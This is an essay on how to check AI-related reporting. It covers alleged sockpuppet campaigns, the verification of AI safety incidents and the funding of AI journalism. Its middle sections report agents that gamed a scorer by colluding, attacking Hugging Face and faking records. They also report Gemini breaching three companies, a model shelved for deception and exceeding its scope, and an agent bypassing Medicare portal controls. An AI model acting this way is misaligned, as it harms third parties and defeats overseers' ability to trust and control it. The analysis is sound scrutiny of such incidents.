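A few weeks after the WIRED report, Lorenz and Johnston investigated two anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear an AI catastrophe. The other belonged to "Jonathan Doomer", also called John Doomer, who claimed to have quit his job to warn the public about AI. *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* linked both accounts to Build American AI and Leading the Future. A sockpuppet is an account whose operator pretends to be someone else.

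Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, the Doomer account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Obsolete notes that people associated with Leading the Future had blamed this kind of language for attacks on Altman. If people working for the industry wrote those posts, they were fabricating the extremism that their allies condemned.

Part of the evidence is timing. The "Doomers are dumb" account appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers in Nevada. The account posted ordinary jokes until October, when Build American AI began to campaign publicly. The account then switched to posting about AI and started arguing with the Doomer account, which began posting about AI the same day.

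The shared date is good evidence that the two accounts were coordinated, though strangers sometimes start a quarrel and keep it going. The ten-day gap is much weaker evidence, because people open accounts on X every day, and a reporter who searches around a known date is likely to find an account that fits.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that almost all the amplification of the posts came from people affiliated with Leading the Future. It names Vlasto and Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who signed the exit letter. Their interest in such obscure accounts is suspicious, but they could have shared the posts as jokes without having paid for them.

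The evidence is weakest on the link between individuals and the organisation. In its headline, the Tech Oversight Project accuses Leading the Future of funding calls for violence, but its text describes the accounts only as "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. Someone who works for a political group can run an offensive account in their spare time, without the group's money or knowledge. A payment for the posts, or an account registered to the group's email address, would be much stronger evidence.

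Weeks before the investigation appeared, Lehane said of the super PAC, "That's not OpenAI". The company did not respond in September to Obsolete's questions about the relationship.

Johnston also found that sexualised fake accounts, several named Melanie, were boosting posts from groups that Leading the Future backs. This is even weaker evidence, because anyone, including an opponent who wants to embarrass a group, can buy fake engagement for its posts.

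### Paying a firm and ordering a deception

A sponsor might ask a PR firm to use fake reporters, or approve the idea when the firm suggests it. It might also ask only for favourable coverage and never find out how the firm produced it. An invoice for "media services" would look the same in all three cases.

To show that the sponsor ordered the deception, a reporter needs evidence of what the sponsor requested or approved. The best evidence would be a contract or message telling the contractor to hide the sponsor's name, or a draft of the fake material with the sponsor's comments. Testimony from contractor staff who received the instruction themselves would also help. If a sponsor learned of the deception and kept paying for it, that would show that it accepted the deception, but not that it ordered it. Leading the Future says it dismissed its vendor after learning of the deception. Dated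 emails between the two could confirm or refute its claim that it had not known earlier.

A criminal case from outside AI shows how specific such evidence can be. The blog emptywheel quotes a US indictment over a covert Russian campaign that paid American commentators. Prosecutors allege that in February 2023 someone using a false identity emailed the founder of a media company a "shortlist of candidates" for a YouTube channel, including two commentators whom the founder then approached. The email allegedly also included a receipt for an $8,000 transfer from a Czech shell company to the founder's firm. If the email is genuine, it connects the money to the instruction. Reporters usually need a leak to get private emails and bank records like these, which prosecutors can obtain by legal order.

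Without such records, reporters often rely on patterns. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which aims to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and asked in the headline whether someone was paying them. The question was fair, but similar wording can also come from shared talking points or from influencers copying one another, and even proof of coordination wouldn't identify the sponsor.

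Technology companies can see account data that reporters can't. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and judged likely to come from China. OpenAI is well placed to detect misuse of its own product, but it has a stake in the US debate about AI, and readers can't examine the account records.

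### Claims about groups that want stricter rules

Critics accuse AI safety groups of running hidden campaigns too. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public hostility to AI. Sacks has since launched his own AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also asked two of the AI safety movement's largest donors for comment. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, declined, and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn did not respond. Large donations can pay for either open advocacy or deception, so they don't support Sacks's charge on their own.

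Humans First favours AI regulation and calls itself a nonpartisan social movement. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the group, calls it astroturf, meaning a sponsored campaign that imitates a grassroots movement. Its evidence is that the people who incorporated Humans First had day jobs at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The Dossier saw an admission of astroturfing in 2026, when Humans First appointed Amy Kremer, a longtime Republican activist, as its chair and announced that it would focus on conservatives, while its progressive staff left to form a separate organisation.

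Supporters of Humans First would have good reason to want to know about the staff connection. But a grant to the Center for AI Safety isn't necessarily a grant to Humans First, just as Targeted Victory's business with Novus wasn't necessarily for Leading the Future. The announcement shows a change of strategy but doesn't show that a sponsor was concealed. Kremer is also a real person who speaks under her own name.

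The Daily Wire argued that some anti-AI groups with conservative branding are really run by people on the left, partly because one group used an online service open only to left-leaning causes. Johnston similarly pointed to technical and legal features that Leading the Future's websites share with those of other Targeted Victory clients. A shared supplier is a useful lead, but it doesn't show who chose the message or paid for it.

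None of these accusations against safety groups includes a fake reporter, a covert payment to an influencer or an instruction to hide a sponsor. That may be partly because investigators who watch the industry will mostly find the industry's campaigns. Finding less about safety groups is therefore weak evidence that those groups behave better. The Midas Project monitors AI companies, and Johnston says an anonymous account from the same political network had attacked him personally. One reader commented under his article that Model Republic's "about" page named no author and that the article should have disclosed its funding.

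## Checking claims about AI safety failures

Johnston could inspect the fake news site's code himself. But when an AI system breaks into someone else's computers or misleads its testers, most of the evidence is in the developer's logs, and the company controls who reads them. The company also often learns of the failure before the public does, so it can choose when and how to describe it publicly.

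Few reporters can repeat the test that revealed a failure. Many of the failures made public in 2026 involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by running programs and searching the web. A reporter would need the same model, instructions and computer systems, and some of the models were never released to the public. Even with the same setup, an agent may behave differently the second time.

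How much a reporter can check depends partly on how a failure becomes public. In 2026, one failure became public through reports by the company and outside investigators, another through a newspaper's questions, a third through a named executive and a fourth through a prime minister.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret code. Hundreds of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

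OpenAI gave its account first, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August, and also published a report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

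OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them left messages for one another through an internal software store, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the practice programs can't be broken into through the required flaw. The agents therefore looked for ways to cheat the program that scored them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers.

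The investigators spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. It removed some details, including some about how it had trained the main model. The investigators also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

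A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the report's copy on the forum LessWrong, called the terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted OpenAI to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates plane crashes in the United States. The criticism is strongest on the questions the agreement left out, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had argued that a full investigation should cover both and might take weeks or months.

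The investigators also had to work out how much of the evidence they were seeing. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, records of what individual agents wrote and did, and then about 200 more. Its staff had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, and they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. After a third visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the activity. To test how complete the set was, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. A reporter who is offered a selection of logs can ask the company who made the selection and request a similar check.

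Hugging Face's security staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the company's own records. Reporters can use these records to check when the attack happened and what the agents reached without relying on OpenAI, but the records don't include the agents' reasoning. Reporters also can't rerun the test, because about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Even the investigators could not query that model.

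Most reporters had to work from the published reports. They added most clearly to what was known about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, a question that was also outside the investigators' scope. In September, OpenAI told The New York Times that its agents had also targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

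### How the logs became a story

Most of the transcripts were too long for the investigators to read in full, so they had AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, search them and pick out excerpts. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues warn that the assistants made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the assistants had lied, but could not rule it out.

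Grinbaum (2026) argues in *The Hermon Moment* that people can understand a record of this size only by turning it into a story with a beginning and a main character. Reuters called the many agents a "swarm", Gizmodo called them a "hierarchical quasi-government", and press coverage presented experiments in which agents risked failing their own tasks as sacrifices for a cause. The title refers to an ancient Jewish text in which 200 angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum expects people to give the agents a similar founding scene, although the logs contain none. The first message on the main board was a request for help, and the agents already had another, less popular board.

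Grinbaum thinks the group was real. The agents developed shared rules, and some cited them as reasons for what they did. He worries more about blame, because a phrase like The Decoder's "rogue AI collective" can draw attention away from the people who built and supervised the agents. The investigators' timeline supports this concern. Agents gained administrator access to the internal software store on 26 June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage there. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the store with a fresh copy and on 7 July approved a restart, a decision that a story about a rogue collective can easily omit. By the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

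Some agents described their own actions as "altruistic" and the investigators wrote of "peer altruism", so the human motives in the coverage did not come only from reporters. Gizmodo's headline, for example, was *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack Hugging Face*. Grinbaum cautions that the reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour. The investigators' AI assistants sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 and a wish to help other agents in 21, with some agents showing more than one motive. The count suggests that altruism was secondary, though the investigators did not have time to check the sorting closely.

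Grinbaum relied on the excerpts in the METR report and acknowledged that nobody knows how representative they are. He also disclosed using OpenAI models to improve his paper's structure and style.

Headlines about concealment departed further from what the logs showed. Reuters wrote that the agents "Tried to Cover Tracks", and Axios listed attempted concealment among the most dramatic discoveries. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, all of them small tests. In the cases they saw, when agents reasoned about altering transcripts, it was always to fool the scorer, which in fact did not read transcripts. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people.

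Reuters' phrase "tried to cover tracks" is literally true, since some agents tried to delete logs, but many readers will picture agents hiding from OpenAI's staff. The investigators found only weak evidence of that. Even a short account can avoid this impression, as Greenblatt (2026) did by mentioning both the scorer and the tampering in one sentence of a summary that shares the full report's title. In Reuters' defence, it was also covering OpenAI's report, and the investigators could not rule out better-hidden cases.

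Cotra later called the attack a "major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence essay she labelled as her personal view. Reporters who quote the essay should distinguish it from the joint findings.

### Gemini and the Wall Street Journal

Google decided not to announce that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test. It confirmed the breaches only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

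In May 2026, Irregular, a security testing firm in Tel Aviv, asked Gemini to retrieve information from a made-up company. A real company had the same name, and the test system, which should have been isolated, was connected to the internet. Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's network. In two other tests, it found login details leaked on public websites and used them to get into two more companies' systems.

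Some headlines added errors. Moon's (2026) *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* attributed the breaches to the testing partner's misconfiguration, but "escaped" suggests that the model broke out, when it could reach the internet because someone had left the connection open. The Hindustan Times headline *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* called the victims AI companies, although Google and Irregular had not identified them.

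Google's confirmation leaves little doubt that the breaches happened. But its claims that Gemini did no damage and stopped once it recognised that the companies were real are favourable to Google, and outsiders can't check them without logs. The best source would be the three companies, which should have their own records of who logged in and when. Google says it informed them, so a reporter who found one could also ask when it was told. Irregular told Google only in late July, about two months after the tests, and a company that heard even later would have gone all summer without knowing its password was easy to guess.

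Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find security weaknesses and report them to the affected organisation. The comparison is weak because organisations that offer bug bounties invite people to look for flaws and set rules for how they do it, and these three companies had not invited anyone.

Because of the Journal's questions, Google could not choose when the incident became public, but it still chose which details to release, and it did not disclose which version of Gemini was involved. According to Hindustan Times, Irregular had also taken part in similar incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed, which gave reporters good reason to ask Irregular's other clients the same question.

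### The model OpenAI did not release

Reports about unreleased models often begin with unnamed insiders, and they become much stronger when someone at the company confirms them on the record. On 28 September, the Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Its named source was Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users what work it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The headline of Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, is much blunter. "Lied" is harsh, but it broadly fits OpenAI's own report of more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. "Accessed apps", meaning without permission,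 matches Jain's description. The basis for "cheated" is less clear, because Gangwar's summary lists ignored instructions, attempts to deceive researchers and actions beyond the assigned task, none of which is clearly cheating.

None of these accounts includes the rate of deceptive answers. "Higher levels of deception" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 40%, which would be very different findings. A reporter could ask which tests OpenAI used, how many times it ran them, and whether it set the pass mark before seeing the results.

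Jain's statement was an admission against OpenAI's interest, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model. The admission may be accurate, but shelving the model also made OpenAI look careful after a summer of incidents, while Sam Altman was calling for slower AI development.

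OpenAI has not released the model, so reporters can't test the claims themselves and have to look for outside testers who had early access. The next release may also help, because OpenAI plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to train it further to correct the behaviour. Reporters can check whether the safety documents for those versions include GPT-6.1 Astra's scores for comparison.

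### The agent in the Medicare portal

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the fourth case to reporters in New York. SBS News reported it under the headline *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), which could alarm anyone with medical records in Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. In the line below the headline, SBS News wrote that the agent was not believed to have reached personal information.

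The agent had entered a portal for Medicare statistics. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, the agent was researching health spending during an internal OpenAI evaluation and worked around the portal's access controls. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server. OpenAI said this was not a deliberate attack and that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". "Hacked" is a fair word for getting around access controls, whatever OpenAI intended, but "Medicare" is too broad a name for a statistics portal.

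The main dispute was about how long OpenAI took to tell the government. A Turkish news story, *Avustralya Başbakanı, OpenAI ajanının Medicare portalına yetkisiz eriştiğini açıkladı*, gives the exact date of the breach and describes how OpenAI reported it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Best evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | The government's server logs |
| August | OpenAI learns of the breach, by its own account | OpenAI's internal records |
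| 10 September | OpenAI writes to the general email address of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | The email |
| 15 September | Services Australia reports the breach to the national cybersecurity centre | The agency's report |
| 23 September | Albanese announces it | His press conference |

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken about three months to report the breach, which is accurate if counted from the breach itself, since the email came 84 days later. If OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, it waited between 10 and 40 days after that. The 84-day delay raises a question about how well OpenAI monitors its agents, while the shorter delay raises one about how quickly it warns people. Albanese also said it was unacceptable to send the message to a general address. His government then took five days to alert its cybersecurity centre and another eight to inform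 the public.

Reporters have more to work with in this case than in the others because a public body holds some of the logs and the email. They can file a records request for both, though the government may withhold security details. The government isn't a neutral source either, because its own access controls failed and it may prefer to talk about OpenAI's conduct. Both sides said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient data, but the forensic investigation was still under way then.

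### Jacob Coxon's warning

Warnings about future AI are harder to check than these cases, which concern events that have already happened. Shakeel Hashim observed that many journalists treat such warnings as marketing. A company that calls its technology dangerous is also telling investors and customers that the technology is powerful.

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he posted a warning that he expected people to dismiss as marketing. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in the thread, which The Indian Express quotes at length in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, so it seems unlikely that he meant to promote either company.

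Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then supported him in public. He wrote that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. This is useful corroboration from someone who still works there, but his estimate runs to about 2036, while Coxon's deadline was the end of the 2020s. Someone could hold Hubinger's view and think extinction by 2030 very unlikely. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for ensuring the safety of AI much smarter than people, a statement unlikely to help the company's marketing.

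The two men also agreed that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN so directly. A story that includes only his most alarming sentence misleads readers about what he thinks. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he called for more coordination between companies and suggested that a temporary pause on improving models might be necessary, although one critic on X complained that he had offered "zero solutions".

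The marketing argument is stronger when applied to the companies themselves. OpenAI wrote in a report on its agents' misbehaviour that the industry could not responsibly keep expanding at full speed "for much longer". The company may well believe this, but the statement may also help it look responsible or shape the rules it will have to follow. One test of sincerity is whether a company accepts a disadvantage. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed such a test when he asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight and invited Altman to join the request. Altman could have good reasons to refuse, for example if he thought the order would slow OpenAI but not its competitors.

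Reporters can check what people at AI companies believe, even though they can't verify a prediction about 2030 in advance. Coxon told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". Other employees could confirm or deny that they use the phrase. A reporter could also ask staff at several companies how likely they think a predicted outcome is by a fixed date, offer anonymity to those who want it, and publish how many declined to answer.

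Some of Coxon's claims about the present can be checked against the logs. He said that OpenAI's agents had hacked into other companies' systems "entirely of their own accord". Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI did not tell the agents to attack Hugging Face, which supports him on the choice of target. But for the test, OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, many of them impossible, and had turned off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking.

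## Who pays for reporting on AI

Few readers study an AI company's logs or a lobbyist's filings, so they depend on reporters to decide what to investigate and how to describe it. That is why it matters who pays those reporters. A conflict of interest is a relationship or payment that gives a reporter or an outlet a reason to favour one side of a story. It can exist without any misconduct, just as a judge has a conflict of interest when her brother appears in her court, even if she would have ruled fairly.

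Newsrooms that take outside money try to keep their editorial independence, meaning that funders and owners have no say over what reporters cover or how, though the rule is a little looser in practice. For example, AJI, the nonprofit behind the Washington news site NOTUS, follows standards from the Institute for Nonprofit News that let a donor pay for coverage of a particular topic but not review or influence the articles. Much of the dispute over AI reporting is about how much it matters that funders can choose the topic.

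### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, pays journalists to report on AI. Most of its money comes from donors who worry about AI risk.

The Tarbell Center's fellowship places reporters in other organisations' newsrooms. According to the center's *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then work as reporters for nine, on salaries of $75,000 to $135,000. Partner newsrooms include NPR, CBS News, Fortune and TechCrunch. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell also offers journalists grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for single projects, according to Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*.

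In October 2026 the Tarbell Center pledged to spend $10 million on newsrooms and larger projects by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) first reported the plan. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the first two grants, which went to NPR's Power and Influence team and to *Machine Gods*, a show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with NPR.

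Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, compared the pledge with about $400,000 that Tarbell had committed over the previous four years. That figure can't include the fellows' salaries, because even at half of today's minimum salary, 16 fellows would have cost $600,000 in a single year. The pledge is still a big increase, but a smaller one than the comparison suggests.

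Manifund, a charitable funding platform, has added up Tarbell's income from public sources. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists $25.99 million from 11 funders since 2022:

- Coefficient Giving, the foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $23.1 million, or 89%.
- Jaan Tallinn gave $2.11 million, or 8%.
- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, gave $150,000, or less than 1%.

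Critics have used a much lower figure for the largest donor. *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese news story from 凤凰网, reports that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and that Fox News put his foundation's gifts to Tarbell at more than $4.7 million. Manifund's total is almost five times that, but it may include recent grants or money promised for later years.

In September 2026 the Tarbell Center returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The decision protected Tarbell's reputation but had little to do with conflicts of interest in AI coverage.

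### Money from AI companies

OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, according to *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026). Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calls the company the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. He says Anthropic has not made such grants. He discloses that he occasionally consults for the two main intermediaries for OpenAI's money, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism.

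OpenAI funds local nonprofit newsrooms through the American Journalism Project. Their first deal, in 2023, paid for grants to 31 newsrooms, and the renewed deal will reach more, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. The Lenfest Institute, which owns The Philadelphia Inquirer, runs an AI programme with OpenAI and Microsoft. The San Francisco Standard got $150,000 from the programme, partly for a new app, on condition that it share what it learns with other newsrooms, according to Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’*.

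OpenAI also pays publishers to license their articles, mostly for undisclosed sums. The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm*, an opinion piece, puts its deal with Axel Springer, the owner of Politico and Business Insider, at roughly $13 million a year for three years.

| Payer | Recipient | Sum | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell | Newsroom fellows | $75,000 to $135,000 each | Reporting on AI |
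| Tarbell | NPR's Power and Influence team | $250,000 | Reporting on AI, money and politics |
| Tarbell | *Machine Gods* | $480,000 | A twice-weekly show about AI |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $10 million, plus $8 million in credits for its products | AI tools and training in local newsrooms |
| OpenAI | Axios | Undisclosed | New local newsrooms; access to part of its archive |
| OpenAI | Axel Springer | About $39 million over three years | A licence to use its articles |

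Tarbell's income since 2022 is almost the same as the total of OpenAI's cash gifts to newsrooms. Tarbell funds coverage more directly because it pays people to write about AI, while most of OpenAI's grants pay for software and training. But the newsrooms also report on OpenAI, and a licensing deal with the company can become part of a publisher's regular income.

OpenAI has also bought a media outlet, the technology talk show TBPN. An owner has more power than a donor because it can replace the hosts or close the show. It can also later withdraw any promise of independence it makes to the staff.

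Tofel compares OpenAI's gifts through Lenfest with what he says the company spent on one congressional primary in Manhattan. He seems to mean Leading the Future's $8 million campaign against Alex Bores, which OpenAI denies funding.

### NBC's late disclosure

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had used legal tactics against its critics, including subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow who had joined NBC the month before.

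*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the story's author. OpenAI's representatives pointed out that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups mentioned in the story, also funded Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the story.

OpenAI was right that readers should have known who helped fund the programme that paid the reporter, because one funder appeared in the story as a target of OpenAI. NBC could have disclosed this in one sentence before publication without weakening the story. By waiting for a complaint, it made an ordinary arrangement look like something it had hidden.

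The tie was weak. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates the institute's gift to 2024, before the fellow's placement. The gift is about 0.6% of the income that Manifund lists, though its share was larger in 2025, before some of the other grants arrived.

The undisclosed funding also gave readers little reason to doubt the main finding, because the groups that received subpoenas could show them to any other reporter. Funding would matter more for the parts of such a story that depend on judgement, such as whether to call a subpoena in a lawsuit an attempt to silence critics. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about its complaint. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, accused the company of trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings".

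### Does safety donors' money bias coverage?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The funders hold a position on AI.
2. Their money selects which reporters or subjects get support.
3. This selection changes what newsrooms publish.
4. Disclosure does not cure the resulting bias.

The funders almost certainly hold a position on AI risk. Moskovitz signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Coefficient Giving told Tani that AI has enormous potential but could pose unprecedented risks, and called this a common-sense view. Manifund files Tarbell under "AI governance, policy, and advocacy" and "AI safety fieldbuilding". Those are Manifund's labels, but they suggest that some AI safety donors see this journalism as part of the cause.

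Moskovitz also has a financial interest through his stake in Anthropic. A donor who fears AI should want reporters to investigate every frontier AI company, while an investor in Anthropic would prefer them to concentrate on its competitors. Critics often don't distinguish between these two motives.

Funders also choose which journalists to support. Downes, an education technology writer, argued of the NBC case that Tarbell "has already exercised its influence through the selection of fellowship winners". Applicants take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before they meet any newsroom, and the winners go through its three-month curriculum. Tarbell says it judges candidates on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not on their opinions. But someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense may be less likely to apply, and a selection panel can unintentionally favor people who share its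 views.

Tarbell openly states its priorities for new grants, which include frontier AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI incidents, China, jobs and AI's "transformative potential". Donors who worried mainly about excessive regulation would probably have chosen different priorities.

Crosson describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. He says Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Unnamed people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media also told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's own editors. If these accounts are true, they rule out interference with a particular article. They don't address Downes's objection, because Tarbell chooses the fellows and the subjects before either reaches an editor.

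Critics have much weaker evidence that the selection changes what newsrooms publish. The Washington Examiner reviewed stories by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, but it gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters. Many of the stories it described were about deepfakes, cheating, chatbots and self-harm, or the energy use of data centres, which almost any AI reporter might cover. The Examiner also listed alleged bigotry in AI models, a topic close to the one that critics of the Horizon fellows accused safety donors of neglecting.

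The newspaper conceded that some fellows had written positive stories. A fellow at the South China Morning Post, for instance, reported that AI had made research at a Chinese technology firm more efficient, and a few days later covered a study of how flattering chatbots might harm mental health. Tani wrote that fellows had produced stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The stories critical of Anthropic are evidence against the charge that Tarbell protects Moskovitz's investment, but not against the charge that it favours worried coverage of AI in general, since a donor worried about AI may want such stories.

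A better test would compare fellows with staff reporters who cover AI for the same newsroom in the same months. People who didn't know who wrote each article could sort the articles by subject and tone. This still wouldn't show what would have happened without the fellowship. NBC announced layoffs in the same month as the subpoena story, so without the fellowship it might have had no reporter in that position.

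Research on other subjects gives the critics some support. Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Philanthropy Affects the Shape of Nonprofit Journalism* summarises work by Martin Scott and co-authors, who found that foundations don't directly restrict journalists' day-to-day control but do change journalism in other ways, such as by tending to favour larger organisations. Survey figures from the Lenfest Institute (2023) are more reassuring. Among nonprofit outlets that donors had offered money for a particular investigation or series, 69% took it, and 83% of those said one reason was that the work was worthwhile or already on their list. However, editors who have taken the money have an obvious motive to say this. Lincoln (2025) notes that scholars have done little research on journalism philanthropy.

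The critics could be right even if no funded article contains an error. If donors pay for 16 extra reporters and all of them write accurate stories about AI's dangers, readers will see more about those dangers than they otherwise would. Whether this is bias depends on how much coverage the dangers deserve, which the two sides dispute.

In November 2026, Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, called on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign, arguing that he had misled people about a relationship. Huang resigned three days later, and the board brought him back that month. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), a partisan article, pointed out that Tarbell funds both Transformer and *Machine Gods*, which had devoted five of its first 11 episodes to Huang. That count does not by itself show that the funding affected coverage, because the resignation of the head of one of the world's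 most important companies is major news. The Wall Street Journal also pursued the story, though it later walked back key parts of its reporting. Freedom Bunker would have needed to show that similar shows without Tarbell funding spent much less time on Huang.

### Disclosure and its limits

Disclosing who funded an article lets readers decide how far to trust its judgements and gives editors a reason to check it more carefully, though it can't undo the selection of a reporter or a subject. Tarbell publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000 and asks its partners to disclose its support. In a Fox News story, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, Briceno (August 2026) accused outlets including TIME and The Verge of not disclosing Tarbell's support. The problem is wider than AI reporting. NORC's *Journalism and Philanthropy* (2023), a study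 of US newsrooms, found that more of them needed written policies on donors and conflicts of interest.

Tofel advises recipients of AI companies' money to name the original source as well as any intermediary. The NBC case shows why, since a note naming only Tarbell would have left out the Future of Life Institute.

A recent allegation about The New York Times involves a more direct tie. 凤凰网, relaying a report by the US site ZeroHedge, reported that the writer Jasmine Sun had received $50,000 in the first half of 2026 from a reporting residency at Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. Omidyar Network had bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares in 2024, which were worth more than $55 million when public trading began. On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Times published an essay by Sun about what the company's employees believe. The essay didn't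 mention the residency.

Omidyar Network said that its residents have full editorial independence, and there is no direct evidence that it interfered. Crosson said that Tarbell, which had also supported Sun, had paid for a different article, in August, in which the outlet disclosed the grant. As summarised in The Week's *Anthropic*, the essay was hardly promotional. It described a company whose chief executive thinks powerful AI might destroy humanity and is building it anyway, though it also portrayed the staff as earnest and not very interested in money.

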